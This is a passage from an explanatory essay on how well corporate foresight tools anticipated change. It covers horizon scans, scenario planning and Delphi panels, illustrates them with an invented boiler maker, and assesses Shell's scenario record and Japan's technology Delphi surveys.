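# How well corporate horizon scanning and scenario planning have anticipated technological discontinuities

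## What are corporate foresight tools, and what counts as anticipating a discontinuity?

Corporate foresight is a company's organised effort to identify possible long-term changes in the world around it and work out what they would mean for its business. It has three main tools. A horizon scan is a regular search for early signs of change outside the organisation. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, usually given without a probability. A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

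Companies use these tools largely to avoid being surprised. Choo (2001), in *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning*, lists this first among the reasons organisations scan. People have long questioned whether the tools work. The planning theorist Igor Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, recalled that when crises hit one firm after another from the early 1950s, commentators blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the firms surprised by the 1973 oil shock had such systems.

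### Technological discontinuities and political shocks

The usual definition of a technological discontinuity comes from a 1986 paper by the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005). They described an advance so large that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive" with the new one. They distinguished competence-enhancing discontinuities, which build on what firms in the industry already know how to do, from competence-destroying ones, which require new skills and knowledge to both develop and make the product.

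Tushman and Anderson expected technological changes that enhance competence to strengthen existing firms and discourage newcomers, and changes that destroy it to bring newcomers in and push old firms out. They tested this on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. The data supported their predictions, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, though the airline industry had no competence-destroying change to test.

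The discontinuities that threaten incumbents (companies established in a market before the change) are competence-destroying, meaning that an abrupt change in what a technology can do or cost makes established products, skills or assets lose much of their value. Electronic calculators are a clear example. According to Rothaermel and Hill, they made the engineering skills of electromechanical calculator firms worthless. They also devalued those firms' service and sales networks, because electronic calculators rarely broke down and any office retailer could sell them.

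But an incumbent can lose its technical edge and still do better than before if the newcomers need something that only it has. Biotechnology firms, for example, needed the specialised assets of established drug companies and formed alliances with them. Rothaermel and Hill followed incumbents in four industries over 26 years and found broad support for this pattern. Incumbents' performance fell where newcomers could get the supporting assets on the open market, and rose where those assets were specialised and incumbents held them. So to anticipate a discontinuity, a company has to foresee both the new technology and which of its own assets will keep their value.

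A political shock can hurt a company just as badly, and it is a different thing. An embargo, a war or a referendum changes prices, access or rules because people decided something, and the technology stays where it was. Take an invented company, Calder Heating, which makes gas boilers for houses in a cool, rainy country and sells them through several thousand independent installers. If a neighbouring state shuts off a gas pipeline, Calder has a terrible year, and when the gas returns its burners and factories are worth roughly what they were before. Now suppose instead that somebody starts selling an electric heat pump that fits in the boiler's cupboard, runs the existing radiators and costs no more to install. Calder's burner designs do not recover from that. (Its installers might, if a gas fitter can learn to put the thing in.)

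Political shocks and technological discontinuities also leave different evidence beforehand. A few officials can decide on an embargo privately within a week, while a new technology usually follows years of patents, prototypes and falling prices that outsiders can inspect. Success in anticipating one is therefore weak evidence of skill in anticipating the other. Planners who foresaw the 1973 oil shock understood governments well but might still have misjudged technical research.

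### Running a PESTLE scan

The most common format for a horizon scan goes back to Francis Aguilar's doctoral research, published in 1967 as *Scanning the Business Environment*. Aguilar took scanning to mean acquiring information about events and relationships outside a company that would help top management decide the company's future course. He divided the outside world into economic, technological, political and social categories (Young, 2023, *PESTEL and scanning*). Later writers added legal and environmental categories, and the initials became PESTLE (or PESTEL).

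At Calder, the strategy office would begin by asking what could change how people in this country heat their homes over the next fifteen years, a question narrow enough to be useful. Five people then read trade journals, patent filings and regulators' consultations, and talk to installers. They record each sign of change on a card with its source and date. After a month they have, say, 120 cards, which they sort under the six headings. A party's promise to cut gas imports is political. The price of electricity relative to gas is economic, neighbours' complaints about humming outdoor units are social, and a draft ban on gas connections in new houses is legal. Milder winters are environmental. A foreign air-conditioner maker's new compressor, which can heat water to 70 degrees, is technological.

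Next the team merges cards that point the same way into "drivers", the forces that could shape the outcome, and plots each driver on a grid of impact against uncertainty. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* gives the same sequence, and calls the drivers that score high on both "critical uncertainties". These go to the scenario team. A driver with a large effect and little uncertainty, such as the number of installers due to retire, can go straight into the ordinary business plan.

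The compressor card is what Ansoff called a weak signal. As Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explain in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, he argued that as a company and its surroundings become more complex, the company takes longer to respond but has less time, so it must start responding while its knowledge is still vague. Ansoff also described three filters that a signal must get through. The surveillance filter consists of the methods a company uses to look for signals. If Calder's scanners read only gas-industry journals, they never write the card. The mentality filter is managers' existing picture of their business, which makes the compressor look like a product for hot countries. The power filter operates when the head of combustion engineering, whose department would shrink if the card were right, asks for another year of study.

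Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that the concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition. Ilmola and Kuusi adopt one from the French futurist Michel Godet, for whom a weak signal is a factor of change "hardly perceptible at present" that will become a strong trend. By that definition, nobody could identify a weak signal until the trend had arrived. It is safer to call a weak signal an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may become important, and to expect that most of Calder's 120 cards will not turn out to matter.

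### Running a two-axis scenario exercise

Scenario methods go back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell has used them since the early 1970s. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) distinguish three schools. Two use quantitative models to look for the most probable futures. The third, intuitive logics, developed around Shell. Its practitioners work in groups, write several scenarios that explore the limits of what is possible, and assign them no probabilities.

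The simplest version uses two axes. (The British government publishes a worksheet for it, the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), which notes that there are various other ways to make scenarios.) At Calder it would run like this:

1. An outside facilitator gathers a dozen senior managers and a few well-informed outsiders with unconventional views. They agree on the question and on a horizon of fifteen years.
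2. From the scan's critical uncertainties they choose two that matter a great deal and could vary independently. Calder's managers choose the installed cost of a heat pump, which either stays at three times that of a boiler or falls to the same level, and the price of electricity relative to gas, which is either high or low.
3. They cross the two axes. This gives four quadrants, and each quadrant is the skeleton of a scenario.
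4. Four sub-groups each turn one skeleton into a story, tracing causes and effects year by year. Calder itself does not appear in the stories, which describe only the world it would have to live in.
5. The managers try their present strategy, and some alternatives, against each of the four worlds. Wright and colleagues note that this step is often crude, with managers giving each option a number of ticks or crosses.
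6. They choose signposts, observable events picked in advance as signs that one scenario is becoming more likely. One of Calder's might be the first heat pump on sale for less than twice the price of a boiler.

The quality of the scenarios depends mostly on the second step, choosing the axes. In a film on Shell's website, the energy analyst Amory Lovins says choosing them correctly is the hardest part.

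### Running a Delphi panel

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group judgement from experts without bringing them together. Wright and colleagues observe that junior people in a scenario workshop may keep quiet about views their seniors would dislike, and that the basic scenario method does nothing to prevent it. Delphi addresses this problem by keeping the experts' answers anonymous.

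Calder recruits 24 experts: engineers, energy economists, installers and a housing official. None of them learns who wrote which answer. The coordinator asks them in what year heat pumps will make up half of all new heating systems sold in the country, and how likely a heat pump is to match the installed price of a boiler within ten years. In the first round, the median answer to the question about sales is nineteen years from now, and the middle half of the answers ranges from eleven to thirty years. The coordinator sends these figures to everyone and asks those outside the middle half for their reasons. One of them, who works on compressors, writes that production costs have halved in four years.

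In the second round, some panellists revise their answers. The median falls to fifteen years, and the middle half of the answers narrows to between eleven and twenty. Almost nobody changes their answer in the third round, so the coordinator stops and reports the median, the spread and the reasons for the remaining disagreement. The panellists now agree more closely, but whether their estimates have become more accurate can only be judged once the outcome is known.

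Planners often use the output of one tool as input to another. The UK Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* groups Delphi, horizon scanning and driver mapping as ways to find out what is changing, and puts scenarios at the next stage, where planners ask what the changes mean.

### How common this work is

Foresight is common in large companies. In *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight*, Schwarz and Kleine report a 2025 survey of 400 senior executives from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of these firms, 42% had a dedicated foresight unit with its own budget and staff, and another 36% placed the work inside existing departments. About 81% used foresight for operational purposes such as setting goals, while 43% used it for long-term strategic planning. About 64% planned three to ten years ahead and only 1.2% planned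 further, so Calder's fifteen-year exercise would be unusual.

These figures cover foresight in general and do not distinguish companies that run Delphi panels from those that circulate a newsletter about trends. They are also based on executives' accounts of their own companies. Of these executives, 99% agree that foresight is highly effective at identifying new customers, but probably not all of them checked whether it was.

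### Five tests of anticipation

Suppose the air-conditioner maker launches a heat pump at the price of a boiler in the ninth year after Calder's exercise, and heat pumps take most new sales within another four years. Whether Calder anticipated this is better judged by five separate tests than by a single yes or no, because a company can be right about one part of a change and badly wrong about another.

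| Test | Calder passes if | Calder fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team name the change? | A document from before the launch describes a heat pump that replaces a boiler at a similar price | The document mentions "electrification" or "new heating technologies" |
| Did it understand the mechanism? | It traces the fall in cost to compressors that air-conditioner makers already mass-produce | It expects heat pumps to spread only with large subsidies |
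| Did it get the timing about right? | It puts the change eight to twelve years away | It puts the change thirty years away |
| Did it get the scale about right? | It expects heat pumps to take most new sales | It expects a niche in newly built flats |
| Did the company act? | Calder starts developing heat pumps, or buys a firm that makes them, before boiler sales fall | Calder files the document |

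Whether a forecast's timing is "about right" is best judged against how long the company needs to respond. If Calder needs four years to design a heat pump and refit a factory, an error of two years does little harm. A forecast of thirty years would have led the board to do nothing, so it would count as a failure even though the change did eventually come. A forecast of two years could also have done damage, because a company that spends heavily on a market too early tends to close the programme before the market arrives.

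The fifth test falls on the company as a whole. A foresight team can pass the other four and see the board ignore it, and a company can act well by luck, or because a founder had a hunch. If scores for foresight and action go into one pot, nobody can tell which of the two broke down. (The test has little meaning for a government panel, which usually has no products to change.)

The number of other changes the team named also matters. If Calder's scan listed 120 changes and gave the heat pump no more emphasis than the milder winters, then naming it showed little foresight. A hit has to be judged alongside the misses and false alarms, so studies of forecasts often report a realisation rate, the share of forecast developments that later happened, along with a rule for counting the ones that came late or only in part.

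### Why "one of our scenarios came true" proves little

Scenario teams sometimes point out afterwards that events followed one of their four stories. With a two-by-two grid, this is close to a logical certainty. For example, if the axes are the price of heat pumps and the price of electricity relative to gas, each will turn out either high or low, so any outcome falls in exactly one quadrant. A team that knew nothing about heating would have scored the same match.

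Calder's managers could instead have chosen the pace of house-building and the strictness of carbon rules as their axes. If house-building was slow and the rules were strict fifteen years later, one of the four scenarios would again have come true, even though it might not have included a cheap heat pump. Calder could then make the same claim of success with this grid as with the one that included heat-pump costs. Only the choice of axes separates the two grids, so that is where to look for evidence of foresight.

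In real exercises, teams tend to put extremes at the ends of an axis, and the outcome often falls in between. No quadrant then matches exactly, and somebody decides afterwards which was nearest, which makes it even easier to claim success. The stories contain information beyond the grid, since they can get causes right or wrong, but a detailed story almost never comes true as a whole. If a scenario contains ten independent particulars and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A fair judge therefore has to ask which particulars were right, and whether they were the ones that mattered to the company. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar and critic of strategic planning, made a related complaint in 1994, which Wright and colleagues cite, that planners who speculate about enough different futures may hit the right one by chance.

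### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Where forecasters do give probabilities, there is a standard way to mark them. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

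A lower score is better, and squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. In Calder's world, a heat pump matches a boiler's price within ten years. A panellist who gave this a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, one who said 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who said 0.05 scores 0.90.

One forecast proves little, though, and the average over many can be surprising. Suppose that a panel considers twenty possible discontinuities, only the heat pump arrives, and a cautious panellist gave each a probability of 0.05. That panellist's penalty is 0.90 for the heat pump and almost nothing for the other nineteen, an average of 0.0475. A panellist who gave all twenty a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.61. The cautious panellist is also perfectly calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often such events happen, since one event in twenty is 5%.

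A third panellist, who dismissed all twenty as impossible, averages 0.05. The cautious panellist, who thought the heat pump was possible, does barely better at 0.0475. With rare events, the Brier score alone hardly separates a company that considered a possibility from one that never did. The score improves much more when a panellist rates the right technology as likelier than the others. A panellist who gave 0.5 to the heat pump and 0.05 to the rest averages about 0.015. So the Brier score is a good measure of a long run of forecasts, and the five tests are better suited to a single discontinuity that changed an industry.

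### May anyone score a scenario?

Many scenario practitioners would reject judging scenarios by their accuracy. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the early 1970s, argued in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985 that scenarios succeed when they change managers' assumptions about how their world works. Kees van der Heijden, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, treated them in *Scenarios* (1996) as material for a conversation through which an organisation learns. On this view, a scenario can succeed even if the events it describes never happen. Shell still takes this view and tells readers that its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen".

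A strategy that holds up in four very different scenarios is probably sturdier than one that managers tested in a single scenario, whether or not any of the four comes true. Leaving out probabilities also has some theoretical support. Probabilities must add up to one, so adding a fifth scenario means taking probability from the other four. The economist George Shackle instead used degrees of disbelief, and a manager's disbelief in one outcome need not change when a colleague thinks of another. Wright and colleagues regard Shackle's theory as a proper foundation for intuitive logics, provided the manager accepts its axioms.

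A sceptic can accept that scenarios are not forecasts and still check them against events. Companies buy scenarios as protection against surprise, and anyone can find out whether a company was surprised. The test is whether any scenario in the set included what eventually hit the company. If the set was meant to explore the limits of the possible and events landed outside those limits, it failed at its purpose. Practitioners judge scenarios this way when they speak informally. In the same film on Shell's website, Napier Collyns, who co-founded the scenario consultancy Global Business Network, remarks that even the most interesting scenarios of ten or fifteen years earlier had not considered how oil and gas production would develop.

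Managers may still judge how likely a scenario is, even when the method assigns no probabilities. Wright and colleagues warn that imagining a sequence of events makes it feel more likely than its separate steps would justify. A manager can therefore come to treat a vivid scenario as a forecast, even if the preface says it isn't one.

The practitioners' objection seems right about Brier scores, which nobody can compute for a scenario without a probability. It also applies to some extent to timing and scale, which a scenario team may never have specified. It is weak against the other tests. Anyone can read the documents to check whether a set of scenarios included the change and got its causes right. And if the aim was to change managers' assumptions, practitioners should want to use what the company did next as evidence.

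### Hindsight, success stories and closed files

The tests are hard to apply honestly because people misremember what they expected. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how probable various outcomes of the trips were, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias also distorts corporate history. Managers recall having known all along, while critics are astonished that anyone missed the compressor card because they forget the other 119 cards in the box. Only a dated document from before the event offers much protection, and even then it matters who chose it and what other documents were available.

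Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Suppose a hundred companies use a worthless tool, ten of them name the coming discontinuity by luck, and only those ten tell their story at conferences. The published record would then contain ten successes and no failures. Something like this seems to happen. Wright and colleagues find that the popular literature on scenarios mostly reports successes, since practitioners are less likely to write up their failures. Research has had a similar weakness. According to a foreword to Rohrbeck's *Corporate Foresight* (2011), earlier studies systematically overestimated the effect of foresight work because they relied mainly on the employees who carried it out. Rohrbeck instead interviewed 42 people who used the results. This is an improvement, although users who remember being helped are also open to hindsight bias.

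Even the choice of examples can mislead. The preface to Rohrbeck's book cites Nokia as an example of a company able to reinvent itself repeatedly, but Nokia had sold its phone business to Microsoft within three years of the book's publication.

The best evidence would be companies' internal foresight files, but companies rarely release them. Ilmola and Kuusi observe that strategy work is too sensitive for outside researchers to access easily, and that companies very seldom record weak signals while filtering them, so in many cases there may be no record to release. What companies publish can also differ from what their managers read. Shell, for example, publishes only some of its scenario thinking. Government panels, which had no sales to lose, have been much more open. Several have published their questions, dates and experts' answers in full, so much of the best-scored evidence on these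 tools comes from governments.

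## What did Shell's scenarios foresee, and what did they miss?

The most often told success story about scenario planning is that of Shell and the 1973 oil crisis. In the book it published for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, Shell says that when the crisis shocked the world economy, its decision makers were ready because they had already imagined one.

Much of the paperwork from Shell's scenario work is open to inspection, which is unusual for a corporate success story. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) goes through the scenario booklets by date, often with page numbers. Michael Jefferson is not a neutral witness, since he joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked in the scenario team, where he thought that Pierre Wack, its best-known leader, was too optimistic. Several of his anecdotes end with him being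 proved right, so his quotations from the booklets deserve more trust than his memories of his own hunches.

### The 1973 oil shock

In January 1971, Shell's planners wrote a paper on how much money the governments of oil-producing countries would take from each exported barrel. The planners apparently could not imagine an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985.

Others at Shell were already less comfortable. Ted Newland, a former head of its Nigerian operations, had led a study of the company's prospects to 2000. He warned that producing countries were growing more assertive and might nationalise their oil, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives.

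Wack and Newland then asked what each producing country would want. As Wack explained in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, the first of his two 1985 articles, the planners compared each country's oil reserves with the amount of money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but more income than it could use, while Indonesia had a large population and a great need for money but far less oil. No country had both ample reserves and a great need for money, so none had a strong reason to pump as much oil as consumers would want. Meanwhile, oil imports into the United States, Western Europe and Japan were growing faster every year, and the spare capacity that had covered earlier emergencies was running out. Producers acting in their national interest would therefore hold back output and raise prices.

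In September 1972, Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top management in a three-hour talk. Three of them, the A family, began with a supply disruption in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement signed in Tehran. In one, markets solved the problem; in another, governments did; in the third, nobody did and there was an energy crisis. In the other three scenarios, the B family, the disruption never came. Wack included these mainly to show managers how much luck their existing plans required. One B scenario needed three "miracles": large oil discoveries everywhere at once, producers happy to drain their fields for money they could not spend, and no war or accident to interrupt supply.

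The planners quantified the scenarios in a January 1973 booklet. In the most extreme, "Energy Crisis", oil reached $6.15 a barrel. That October, Arab producers imposed an embargo on Western countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and within weeks the price rose from about $2.50 to $11.

Shell passes the first of the five tests because the team had named the change in writing. It mostly passes the second. The A scenarios did not include the war that set off the embargo, but their central argument was the tight market that made the embargo so effective, and Wack had listed the absence of wars among his miracles.

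It is harder to say whether the scenarios got the timing right. The planners expected the disruption about three years after Wack's talk, but it came after thirteen months. Wack estimated that a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service. Thirteen months was long enough to cancel a planned refinery, but far too short to change the company's direction.

On scale, Shell fails. The highest scenario had the price rising by about $3.65, and it actually rose by about $8.50, so the most extreme future in the set contained less than half of the increase. Jefferson adds that Shell's planners also underestimated the damage to growth and inflation. (He recalls having privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, but he cites no document for this.)

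The evidence on whether Shell acted on its scenarios is mixed. Wack himself wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for the A scenarios. The events of October 1973 persuaded the rest. Shell's anniversary book credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and installations that the company sold or chose not to replace, but it lists no refineries and shows no calculation. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) mentions a gas plant in Brunei as part of Shell's preparation, but that plant opened in 1972. If facilities took five years to build, Shell must have committed to it before Wack had presented anything.

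Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts they affected Shell's operating strategy at all, but Turnbull disagrees, citing Wack's papers. Fosbrook (2017) argues in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that scenario planning later gained its standing from the charisma of its practitioners. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) similarly describes Wack's articles and the later work of his disciple Peter Schwartz as creating a myth.

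The name "the rapids" is a small example of how such a myth could grow. Wack's 1985 article gives this name to the 1973 scenarios and presents them as the version that finally got through to managers before the embargo. Jefferson, who owns the booklets, says the term first appeared in the one issued in October 1974, a year after the embargo, though Wack may have used the image earlier in his talks.

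Shell was also not alone in expecting shortages. Turnbull notes that other oil companies were warning governments about them, and Andersson notes that President Nixon had to acknowledge a coming fuel shortage in 1972. A fair assessment would compare Shell's planners with those at rival companies, but nobody seems to have published one.

Even if Shell's planners deserve full credit for foreseeing the 1973 oil shock, this is little evidence that they could foresee technological discontinuities, because the shock was political. Wack's team did well by working out the interests of a dozen or so states, and that skill is not much use for judging whether a reactor will run at a profit. The same booklets also contain forecasts about reactors, which are a more relevant test.

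### Nuclear power, solar power and hydrogen

Shell's first large technological investment prompted by the scenarios went badly. In one of the four 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy, and the planners reasoned that higher oil prices would speed the adoption of both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, an American company that had designed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, who ran Group Planning, later said that the planners' work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the half share.

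In this case the board acted on the planners' foresight, and the result was a costly mistake. The planners were right that the world would want a substitute for oil, but they couldn't infer from this how long a nuclear plant would take to build, which some of their colleagues had already raised as a problem in 1971.

Shell's planners were slow to lower their expectations for nuclear power. A January 1976 booklet showed it approaching 50% of electricity generation by 1990, but included a "nuclear disappointment" case for doubters. In June 1978 the planners accepted that lead times ruled out any significant advance in the next five years. Nuclear plants produced about 17% of the world's electricity in 1990 and about 9% in 2024.

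Shell did much better on solar power. In a January 1977 booklet that looked ahead to 2000, it picked photovoltaic cells as the non-oil source most likely to challenge coal and nuclear power. They were also the only such source whose costs it expected to fall steeply. It suggested that by 2000 the cost might be a tenth of its 1985 level, but thought solar would have no major impact until the first few decades of the 21st century.

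The last of these judgements was very accurate. Solar panels supplied less than 0.2% of the world's electricity in 2010, about 1% in 2015 and about 7% in 2024. Panel prices fell, as the planners forecast, but more slowly. They dropped by roughly half between 1985 and 2000, and the tenfold drop took until the early 2010s. The planners also expected wind power to cost more than solar, yet wind became a substantial source of electricity first.

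Shell's 1992 scenarios contain the best single technological forecast in Jefferson's history. In one of the two, "New Frontiers", solar and other renewable sources could generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places by 2020. That year, the International Energy Agency reported in its *World Energy Outlook* that new solar plants were cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries. The match is strong because the planners named the technology, the comparison and the year 28 years ahead. They were less accurate about the cause, since "New Frontiers" centred on liberalised markets, while German subsidies and Chinese mass production drove much of the fall in solar costs.

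Nine years later, in 2001, Shell's planners were more pessimistic about renewables. In "Dynamics as Usual", one of their two scenarios, wind and solar grew by about 20% a year for two decades with government help. Growth then stalled. Rural residents objected to wind farms, energy storage made little progress, and solar gained only niche markets until a new generation of renewables arrived around 2025.

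The scenario's growth rate of 20% a year was about right for wind, but solar generation grew by about 40% a year. Twenty years of 20% growth would have multiplied solar output by 38, but world output rose from about 1 terawatt-hour in 2000 to about 850 in 2020. It more than doubled again by 2024, whereas in the scenario it stagnated in those years. Local opposition to wind farms emerged, as predicted. But lithium-ion battery packs became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, so the scenario was also wrong about storage.

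The other 2001 scenario, "The Spirit of the Coming Age", relied on hydrogen fuel cells spreading after 2025 as a source of heat and power. Companies would first make the hydrogen from fossil fuels and bury the carbon dioxide, and large renewable schemes would take over from about 2030. Jefferson recalls that enthusiasm for fuel cells was at a peak in 2001 but soon faded.

This scenario still has time to run, but it has started poorly. The world produced nearly 100 million tonnes of hydrogen in 2024, mostly for refineries and chemical plants, and less than 1% of it came from low-emission methods. In the same year, drivers bought about 17 million battery and plug-in hybrid cars and fewer than 20,000 that ran on fuel cells. (Electric vehicles had received one sentence in Shell's 1971 scenarios.)

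Jefferson also compares Shell's 2008 and 2013 scenarios with what followed. He judges that, up to 2022, new technologies had spread at the faster end of the scenarios' ranges and policy had moved at close to the slowest end. He states this in one sentence without figures, and the ranges were wide. His judgement fits what happened to solar after 2001, but not nuclear power or hydrogen, where Shell's planners expected too much. The difference may be because factories mass-produce solar cells and batteries and improve with practice, while reactors are built one at a time, but a handful of technologies is too few to confirm this.

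Shell's response to solar is harder to admire. It had named the technology in 1977 and the crossover date in 1992. In March 2009, *The Guardian* reported that Shell was dropping wind, solar and hydro power in favour of biofuels, about a decade before solar became the cheapest new source of electricity in much of the world. This fails the fifth test even if, as Jefferson argues, attractive investments outside fossil fuels were hard to find. They may have been, since many early solar companies went bankrupt, and foreseeing that a technology will be cheap is different from knowing how to make money from it.

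### Shell in Russia

Vecchiato's study of Shell in Russia between 1994 and 2016 is the best evidence that scenarios can help a company even when they miss the main events. He used company documents, press reports and 26 interviews from 2002 to 2010 with managers and outside experts.

Shell led Sakhalin II, a project off an island in Russia's far east, under a contract signed in the Yeltsin years on very favourable terms. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, Shell had to decide whether to spend about $10 billion on the second phase, a gas field with pipelines and a plant to liquefy the gas for export. In its scenarios at the time, gas either overtook oil as the leading fuel or did not, and the new government either stayed friendly to foreign investors or tried to take control.

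As evidence accumulated, managers came to expect gas and an interventionist government. Before committing the money in May 2003, they asked for and got an official letter in which the Russian government promised to honour the contract.

The scenarios missed nearly all the specific events that followed. Vecchiato lists the state's takeover of the gas company Gazprom and the granting of its export monopoly, the arrest of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky and the break-up of his company, the doubling of the project's cost to $20 billion, and the suspension of its environmental licences in 2006. But managers already believed that the government wanted control and that the pipelines and gas plant mattered most, so they knew what to give up. In December 2006 Shell cut its stake from 55% to 27.5% and let Gazprom take the majority. Shell got the licences back, and exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil,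 which ran the neighbouring project and refused Gazprom's terms, was still arguing about its gas in late 2017.

Vecchiato counts this as a success for scenario planning, and the 2003 letter is good evidence, because managers took a specific precaution against a danger that one of their scenarios described. The rest of the case is more doubtful. When a company writes down both sides of a question, one is likely to look right later. The comparison involves two companies, which differed in their partners and fields as well as their planning. Vecchiato also counts the outcome as a success even though it included losing control of the project.

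The belief in gas was also only partly correct. In 2004 a senior Shell executive, citing the scenarios, said that gas could overtake oil as the world's leading fuel by 2025. In 2024 oil still supplied about a third of the world's energy, and gas about a quarter. Later events supported the belief about the Russian government. Shell announced its withdrawal after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a few months later the government transferred the project to a new Russian company.

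### The 1979 shock, the 1986 price fall and the Soviet collapse

Shell is also credited with foreseeing events after the 1973 oil shock. A profile of Wack in the magazine strategy+business claims that scenarios warned Shell's directors of the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. The account in Shell's own book is more cautious about 1979 and the Soviet Union, and claims that scenarios helped the company to "anticipate, adapt and respond".

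In June 1978, the year before revolution in Iran sent oil prices up again, a Shell scenario booklet mentioned the possibility of a political "accident" such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. Jefferson says that he put it there. He had come to believe in 1976 that the Shah would fall, and only one colleague, Hans DuMoulin, agreed with him. By his account, Wack and Newland paid too little attention to the growing risks in the Middle East, and they ignored gloomy assessments from at least three colleagues or accepted them late. A passing mention that the team's leaders did not believe is a weak form of foresight, so "alerted" is too strong a word. This is also Jefferson's side of an old office argument, and Wack, who died in 1997, cannot answer it.

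Shell has a better claim to have foreseen the fall in oil prices. In November 1979, its European organisation issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which prices rose sharply, eventually fell and then recovered a little. Prices did roughly that over the next seven years. Jefferson, who was responsible for the scenario, used it in 1981 to persuade refinery planners not to expand. According to an editor's note to Wack's 1985 article, other companies were stockpiling oil that year after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus before prices dropped. Because the note appeared before the crash of 1986, it is less open to hindsight than most of these stories. Yet Jefferson himself concludes that Shell failed to focus on the price collapse soon enough. Most likely, the European organisation saw the collapse coming and the central planners, who did not issue their own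 "Hard Times" until March 1981, were slower.

The Soviet claim is the least documented. Shell's book mentions workshops, held long before the Berlin Wall came down, in which participants imagined markets opening in Eastern Europe, but it gives no titles or dates. The most specific account is by Peter Schwartz, who led the scenario team in the 1980s. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he described a 1983 scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which economic failure forced the Soviet Union to open up and reform. If the original matches his account, it was good political analysis. But he published that account in the year the Soviet Union dissolved, and the scenario he described was one of reform rather than collapse.

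Hiar (2020), in *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*, reports that Shell had reduced the number of scenarios in each set over the years from six or seven to three, then two, and most recently one, and that critics thought the team had become preoccupied with climate change. When the coronavirus pandemic arrived, Shell lost nearly half its market value in about six months. Its chief executive, Ben van Beurden, said that a pandemic had been "very clearly in our risk matrix", but that its economic effect was always going to be difficult to assess.

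## How accurate have Delphi panels been about technology?

Shell's scenarios are awkward to score because they carried no probabilities and often only loose dates. Delphi panels usually give a year for each technology, so their forecasts can be checked later. The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, producing the longest scored record of its kind. It continued the surveys after the 1973 oil shock. According to Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, most other countries lost interest in such exercises then because the exercises had failed to foresee the shock.

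This evidence comes from government panels with thousands of respondents. A company that consults two dozen people might get more or less accurate forecasts, but there seems to be no comparable record for companies.

Experts drew up 644 topics for the first survey, each a sentence describing something that might happen, such as the development of solar cells that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The fifth survey, in 1992, had 1,149 topics. Between about 1,300 and 2,500 people answered each of the five surveys. They looked 30 years ahead and, in two rounds, gave a date for each topic. The organisers took the median year as the forecast.

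The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the survey since the fifth edition, still uses much the same design. The twelfth edition has about 836 topics and two rounds, and it looks ahead to 2055, according to the institute's *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024).

### Seventy per cent or ten per cent

In 2009, twelve panels of experts went back through the first five surveys and marked each topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. Around 70% had come true at least in part, as Yokoo (2011), a NISTEP researcher, reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

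The Institute for Future Engineering, a research foundation that works with NISTEP on the surveys, distinguished full from partial realisation in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. It assessed each survey about twenty years after it was conducted. The last two columns below are derived from its figures.

| Survey | Year of verdict | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | At least partly | Counting partial as half |
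|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% | 53% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 46% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 44% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39% |

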